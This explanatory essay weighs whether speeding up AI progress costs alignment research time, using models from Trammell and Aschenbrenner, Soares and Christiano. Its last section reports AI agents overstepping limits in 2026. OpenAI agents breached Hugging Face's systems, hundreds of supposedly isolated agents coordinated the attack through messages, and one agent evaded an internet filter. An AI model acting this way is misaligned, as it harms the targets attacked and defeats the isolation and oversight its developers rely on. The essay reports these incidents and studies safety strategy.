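Christiano's claim that faster growth is neutral for alignment holds if growth speeds up safety and capabilities research by the same proportion. Yudkowsky could agree with that and still object to growth, because he argues that the same proportional increase in resources speeds up the two kinds of research by different amounts.

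*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) draws a distinction that helps clarify the disagreement over faster growth. Some risks build up with every year spent at a given level of technology. A world with nuclear weapons and poor safeguards, for example, is in danger for as long as it stays that way. Other risks come from taking a step, such as running an experiment in an advanced virology laboratory or switching on an AI whose effects nobody can predict. Faster growth reduces the number of years spent in danger, but not the number of risky steps.

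Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow the yearly risk from new steps to rise with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Twice the speed halves the time each step takes, so, leaving aside any change in policy, the total risk from a given series of steps is:

total risk ∝ speed^(ζ − 1)

At ζ = 1, speed doesn't affect total risk, so taking ten steps in five years is as dangerous as taking them in ten. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. When ζ is above 1, taking steps close together is more dangerous than spreading them out. This could happen if safety researchers need serial time to learn from one step before anybody takes the next. At ζ = 0, risk depends only on the number of years, so doubling the speed halves the total.

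The main positions in the debate fit into this formula. War is mostly a risk per year, which supports Christiano's 2013 case for growth. If AI is a risk per step and safety research keeps pace with growth, ζ is 1 and the speed of growth hardly matters, as he later argued. If safety research falls behind when growth is faster, ζ is above 1 and Yudkowsky is right about that part of the risk.

Now let Y be the total risk that builds up per year and T the total risk from steps, with both small. A slight acceleration of everything raises the overall risk if:

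(ζ − 1) × T > Y

If the steps towards advanced AI carry a total risk of 10% and the yearly risks along the way add up to 2%, faster growth does harm when ζ is above 1.2. Someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger can therefore oppose faster growth even if it makes each step only slightly riskier. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but it should depend on the kind of growth. It should stay close to 1 if growth mostly makes individual researchers in both fields more productive. The more growth consists of extra people and chips that capabilities research can use better than safety research can, the further ζ should rise above 1.

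## Whether speeding up AI costs safety more time than it gains

General economic growth changes the date of advanced AI only slightly, but a researcher who finds a better way to train models directly brings it closer. Some people who do this work say it benefits safety overall because it advances alignment more than capabilities, perhaps by two units for every one. Soares disagreed in a 2022 post. He thought that most research of this kind does more harm than good, because it reduces the time left for work that must be done in sequence, in exchange for alignment work that many people could do in parallel. He didn't think a lack of parallel work was what held alignment back.

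Suppose the longest chain of alignment steps that must be done in order takes 25 years, and a project does two years' worth of alignment research but brings advanced AI forward by one year. If the research takes two years off the chain, 23 years of work remain, and alignment gains a year overall. If other people could have done the same research alongside the chain, the chain still takes 25 years, and alignment loses a year. The project helps only if it shortens the chain by more than it shortens the time until advanced AI.

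Soares was much more positive about some theoretical research into how minds and optimisation work, even though it might also advance capabilities. He thought its contribution to alignment was more serial. The people doing it also don't publish record-breaking models, and other AI developers pay them little attention, so an accidental capabilities discovery would be less likely to spread. He still wanted them to keep large advances to themselves.

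One reader pointed out that such a test is hard to apply. Most of the ways research might help alignment lie in the future, so researchers, including theorists, can reach almost any conclusion about their own work and are naturally tempted to conclude that it does good.

### More researchers at the end

Soares presented the disagreement as an invented conversation loosely based on real ones. A conscientious capabilities researcher tells him that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study. The researcher wants to help build one now and promises to stop when the work becomes dangerous.

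Soares doubts that much time would be left by then. Different groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, so one person's restraint won't hold the others back. He expects the field to publish most of its crucial ideas before it learns to keep them secret, and he thinks computer security is too poor to protect the rest. He also expects excited people to convince themselves that it is safe to continue.

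The researcher concedes that there may be few calendar years left, but expects far more researcher-years. The researcher's reasoning is that once a misaligned AI exists, the best minds will want to study it, and anyone who can fix it will make money. Soares doubts this too, but argues that the extra researchers wouldn't be enough even if they came. He says a field that has to rethink its basic concepts several times can't do so in five years, however many people join it.

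If 300 alignment researchers worked for twenty years and 10,000 then worked for five, the last five years would supply 89% of the researcher-years but only 20% of the serial time. Someone who thinks alignment needs labour would therefore give up some of the first twenty years to get a better last five, but someone who thinks it needs a long sequence of ideas would not.

### When nobody knows the date

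In Soares's original example, a 25-year chain of research faces a fixed deadline. Suppose instead that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The research can finish in time if AI takes more than 25 years to arrive, which has a probability of 25/40, or 62.5%. If someone's work brings every possible arrival date forward by two years, the range becomes 8 to 48 years and the probability falls to 23/40, or 57.5%.

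Success requires good enough parallel work as well as enough time. Let p be the chance of success given enough time. The overall chance is 0.625 × p without the acceleration and 0.575 × p with it, so the trade breaks even if the extra parallel work multiplies p by 0.625/0.575, or about 1.09. For example, a p of 50% would have to rise to 54.3%.

More generally, if the latest possible date is b years away, the chain takes L years and the acceleration is d years, then:

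required rise in p = d / (b − L − d)

The formula applies when the chain is at least as long as the shortest possible wait for AI. With two years of acceleration and the same range of dates, the length of the chain makes a large difference:

| Longest chain | Enough time before | Enough time after | Required rise in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 100% | 100% | none |
| 10 years | 100% | 95% | 5% |
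| 25 years | 62.5% | 57.5% | 9% |
| 40 years | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 46 years | 10% | 5% | 100% |

If alignment requires a chain of sequential research lasting more than 50 years, it would be too late anyway, so speeding up AI would not make it any less likely to arrive in time. Soares's argument is strongest for someone who thinks the chain is long but might still be finished in time.

The trade also gets worse the more parallel work is already done. With a 25-year chain, a p of 20% has to rise only to 21.7% to make up for the lost time, which a good research programme might manage, but a p of 90% has to rise to 97.8%. Above 92%, no amount of parallel work is enough. Even where p is low today, people may be able to raise it without speeding up AI. In Soares's example, they could start the divisible work at almost any point in the first two decades and still finish it in time. AI agents that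 test alignment methods cheaply make this work even less scarce, so there is less reason to give up serial time for it.

The effect of acceleration also depends on the range of possible dates. If AI will arrive between two and twelve years from now and the chain takes five years, there is enough time in 70% of cases. Speeding up AI by two years reduces this to 50%, and p would have to rise by 40% to compensate. The drop of 20 percentage points is four times as large as before because the range of possible dates is a quarter as long.

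### How much one project speeds AI up

Hardly any safety project could make powerful AI arrive two years sooner. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on training models with human feedback, which makes them both better behaved and more useful. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that the method wasn't yet very important to AI companies' profits, and that others were increasingly likely to develop it anyway. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. In the example with a 25-year chain, losing five days lowers the chance of having enough time by 0.03 percentage points, and p has to rise by only about 0.05% to compensate.

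Before Christiano added this estimate, a commenter had disputed the post's claim that the method mattered little commercially. The commenter credited human feedback with most of the success of ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that its effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Almost no other laboratory had built such a training system, so the commenter doubted that another would soon have done the same. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He said people had underestimated language models, and he thought the next major release would have corrected this anyway. He also argued that if every comparable event had as large an effect as the commenter claimed, the total would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment.

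Conjecture, an AI safety company, published *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023) as a reply to Christiano. It argued that progress is exponential until a research direction runs out, so a small push now can have large consequences later. Several readers thought the arithmetic was wrong. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that improves them by 10% makes every later milestone arrive log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, earlier, whether the discovery comes today or in five years. One reader noticed that the "small" push in Conjecture's chart equaled between a third and a half of all the time remaining.

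Conjecture answered that money compounds, so if investment grows by 20% a year, a discovery that attracts $2 billion today will have attracted far more in ten years. The $2 billion would grow to about $12 billion, but if all other investment grows at the same rate, the discovery's share of the total stays the same.

Conjecture would have a better case if capabilities grew at a rate that rose in proportion to their level, as they might if AI increasingly did AI research. In the simplest model of this kind, capabilities grow without limit as a particular date approaches, and a 10% improvement cuts the remaining time by 9%. An improvement made twenty years before that date would bring it 22 months closer, while one made two years before would bring it two months closer. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore have more reason than others to worry about early acceleration.

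Another comment in the thread, apparently by Christiano himself, estimates the harm as a fraction of the good that safety research does:

harm / benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, between 1% and 10%. B is how much these researchers advance capabilities, as a fraction of what they would if they worked on capabilities directly, perhaps 10%. C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, perhaps ten. Multiplying the three gives a harm between 1% and 10% of the benefit. The comment concludes that researchers should pay some attention to side effects but shouldn't let them determine which safety projects to pursue. It also says that Soares gave no real evidence for his claim that alignment research is serial and capabilities research is parallel.

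However, it is hard to set that claim aside in the estimate, because the claim largely determines C. If the time needed to solve alignment depends on its longest chain of sequential work, an extra month of parallel work is worth almost nothing, while speeding up AI by a month removes time that the chain needs. C could then be in the hundreds. The estimate shows that side effects are small if parallel safety work is valuable, but Soares denies that such work is valuable.

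### Early years and late years

Soares's model treats every year before advanced AI as equally useful, but Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are much closer to being dangerous. They can then study a model that actually cheats or deceives, instead of guessing how one might. More people will also be working on the problem by then. In 2023, Christiano thought most safety work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done at that later stage.

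He also expected that slowing AI early would make it faster later. If companies put off an obvious improvement, or spend less on training than they could, they build up unused progress, often called an overhang, which they can use up quickly once the incentives grow. He would prefer that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because companies that already spend a lot have less room to increase spending suddenly. In a discussion of AI agents, he compared the results of low investment to dry tinder.

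In reply to Conjecture, Christiano (again the comment appears to be his) gave an example. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because companies still need time to make chips, train staff and build products. The early period then loses a year and the late period gains half a year. If late years are twice as valuable as early ones, the gain and the loss are equal. With g for the late years gained per early year lost and w for how much more a late year is worth:

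net gain, in early years = g × w − 1

Suppose half of the lost time comes back later (g = 0.5) and a late year is worth two early ones (w = 2). Then the gain equals the loss. If a late year is instead worth ten early ones, each early year lost brings a net gain worth four early years. If only a tenth of the lost time comes back and a late year is worth two early ones, the net loss is 0.8 of an early year.

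Whether w is high depends partly on the kind of work. Suppose advanced AI is ten years away and realistic systems to study will exist only in the last two years. Christiano's trade shortens the early period from eight years to seven and lengthens the late one from two years to two and a half, so advanced AI arrives after nine and a half years. A theoretical problem that takes ten years to solve, starting today, would then be solved six months too late. A series of experiments that takes 28 months and can't begin without realistic systems would finish two months before advanced AI arrives instead of four months after. So Soares and Christiano could agree on how the trade changes the timeline and still disagree about its value, because they expect different research to be on the longest chain.

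Even so, Christiano was not recommending acceleration. In a conversation recorded by the funder Open Philanthropy (2015), he was very unsure whether faster AI progress raised or lowered existential risk. By 2023 he thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level in about 2018 and then advanced more slowly, giving the world more time to respond. The AI company Conjecture put the turning point slightly earlier, at about GPT-2. Christiano added that he might eventually change his mind if safety work done in 2023 turned out to have made very little difference.

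Speeding up AI now may also add no extra time later. A researcher at AI Impacts replied that, in the past advances the group had looked at in AI and other technologies, a large advance didn't seem to slow progress afterwards. If AI behaves the same way, g is close to zero and the lost year isn't regained. The researcher called this work very preliminary, with incomplete data and no rigorous statistics. The data also came from technologies that were still improving steadily, so the work was unlikely to show what happens when easy ideas run out.

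Another commenter described a harmless acceleration. Suppose AI is ten years away and pressing a button produces five years of capabilities research at once. Capabilities research then stops for five years before continuing exactly as it would have, with the same budgets and ideas. Safety researchers get five years with better systems, and AI still arrives in ten years. Real acceleration is different because impressive systems attract investors and give other developers ideas. The commenter thought using up an overhang was clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly have done so anyway and doing it early didn't affect later progress.

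A reader of Soares's post thought the most important quantity was the time between people understanding roughly how to build general AI and someone building a strong superintelligence. The reader guessed that each doubling of this period was worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and thought that keeping actual systems close to what was technically possible might lengthen it. Someone asked why safety-minded capabilities researchers would bring the start of the period forward more than the end. This amounts to asking how large g is, which nobody in these discussions had measured.

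Even if late years are better for most work, some work has to start early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time. A theoretical problem that takes 25 years to solve would be an even clearer example. A field that saves its effort for the last two years will have plenty of people and good systems, but they can't finish work that needed to start ten years earlier.

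### Arguments against slowing down

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several common objections to slowing AI down, including that it would only postpone disaster by a few years. This objection assumes that the extra years would achieve nothing. That is true if the longest sequence of dependent steps in alignment research would take far longer than the delay, but false if that sequence is nearly complete.

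A delay also leaves the world exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to compare this added risk with the reduction in AI risk. Its author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would take about fifty years to remove nearly all of this risk. Under these assumptions, each year of delay lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. Risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add only about 0.003 points a year, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord.

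New technologies such as engineered viruses are a bigger worry. Ord's figures for them total about 8% over a century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly, which is still much less than one point. But the danger could arrive suddenly with a particular invention, and an aligned superintelligence might have prevented it. The paper also assumes that alignment progresses at a constant rate. If progress instead depends on a long chain of steps, one particular year of delay would determine whether alignment is ready, while most others would have no effect.

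The same paper gives another reason to worry about an overhang. As hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a superintelligence, including small ones without safety teams. Heavy spending by the largest laboratories would prevent this, but it could also bring superintelligence closer. The author suggests slowing hardware progress instead, but admits this would be difficult.

*Optimal timing for superintelligence* considers the question only from the point of view of people alive today, who have an interest in speed that future generations don't share. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence could save most of them, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of everyone dying by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. The estimate of one point a year would only just justify the delay. The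 author doesn't claim that this is the right moral view overall, only that it may be part of one. A critic worried that people would quote the analysis as support for acceleration anyway.

One forum writer proposes recruiting capabilities researchers into safety, which would slow AI and give safety both more labour and more time. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, and 100 move from capabilities to safety. With the duplication exponents used earlier, 0.75 for capabilities and 0.5 for safety, capabilities research would slow to 92% of its previous speed and safety research would become 41% faster. If advanced AI had been ten years away, it would now be nearly eleven. The newcomers would need training, and companies could replace them, so the real gain would be smaller.

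### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "an extra year or two". An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for a slower pace. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

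How much an extra year or two would help depends on the length of the chain. Suppose, as before, that AI arrives between two and twelve years from now. If alignment needs five more years, there is enough time in 70% of cases. An extra year raises this to 80%, and two years raise it to 90%. If alignment needs one year, there is already enough time. If it needs 25 years of human work, an extra year or two makes no difference unless automated researchers can work through the sequence much faster than people.

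*Slowing AI* adds that, besides allowing more research, time lets governments respond and lets developers devote the extra resources needed to make a powerful system safe. Developers can do this only if the system exists, which favours slowing down late rather than early.

The pauses so far have lasted weeks. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

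Part of this time went to investigating the attack, and METR published an independent investigation two days before OpenAI restarted the large run. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many people or programs can read those messages in parallel. But developers can't design the right safeguard until someone has worked out how the agents got round the old one, and they can't test it until they have built it. These steps are sequential, but each takes only days or weeks. They are part of what one of Soares's critics called the craft of alignment, which is very different work from spending a decade replacing the field's concepts.

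One round of repairs wasn't enough. On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. This condition suits sequential work better than a fixed number of weeks, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds the repairs will take.

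These pauses are the kind of late time that Christiano values, because engineers had real failures to study. But they probably added much less serial time for the whole field than for the companies that paused. A two-week pause at one company delays advanced AI by at most two weeks, and by less if a competitor would have built it first or if the company later catches up using chips and ideas it saved. In the example where AI arrives in two to twelve years, a full two-week delay raises the chance of having enough time by 0.4 percentage points.

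Longer pauses need more agreement, which may become harder to reach. One forum commenter expects competition to get worse as AI creates more value, so that companies and governments will see each month of delay as a bigger loss than the last. On this view, a pause is easiest to arrange early, when Christiano thinks it is least useful. In late September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
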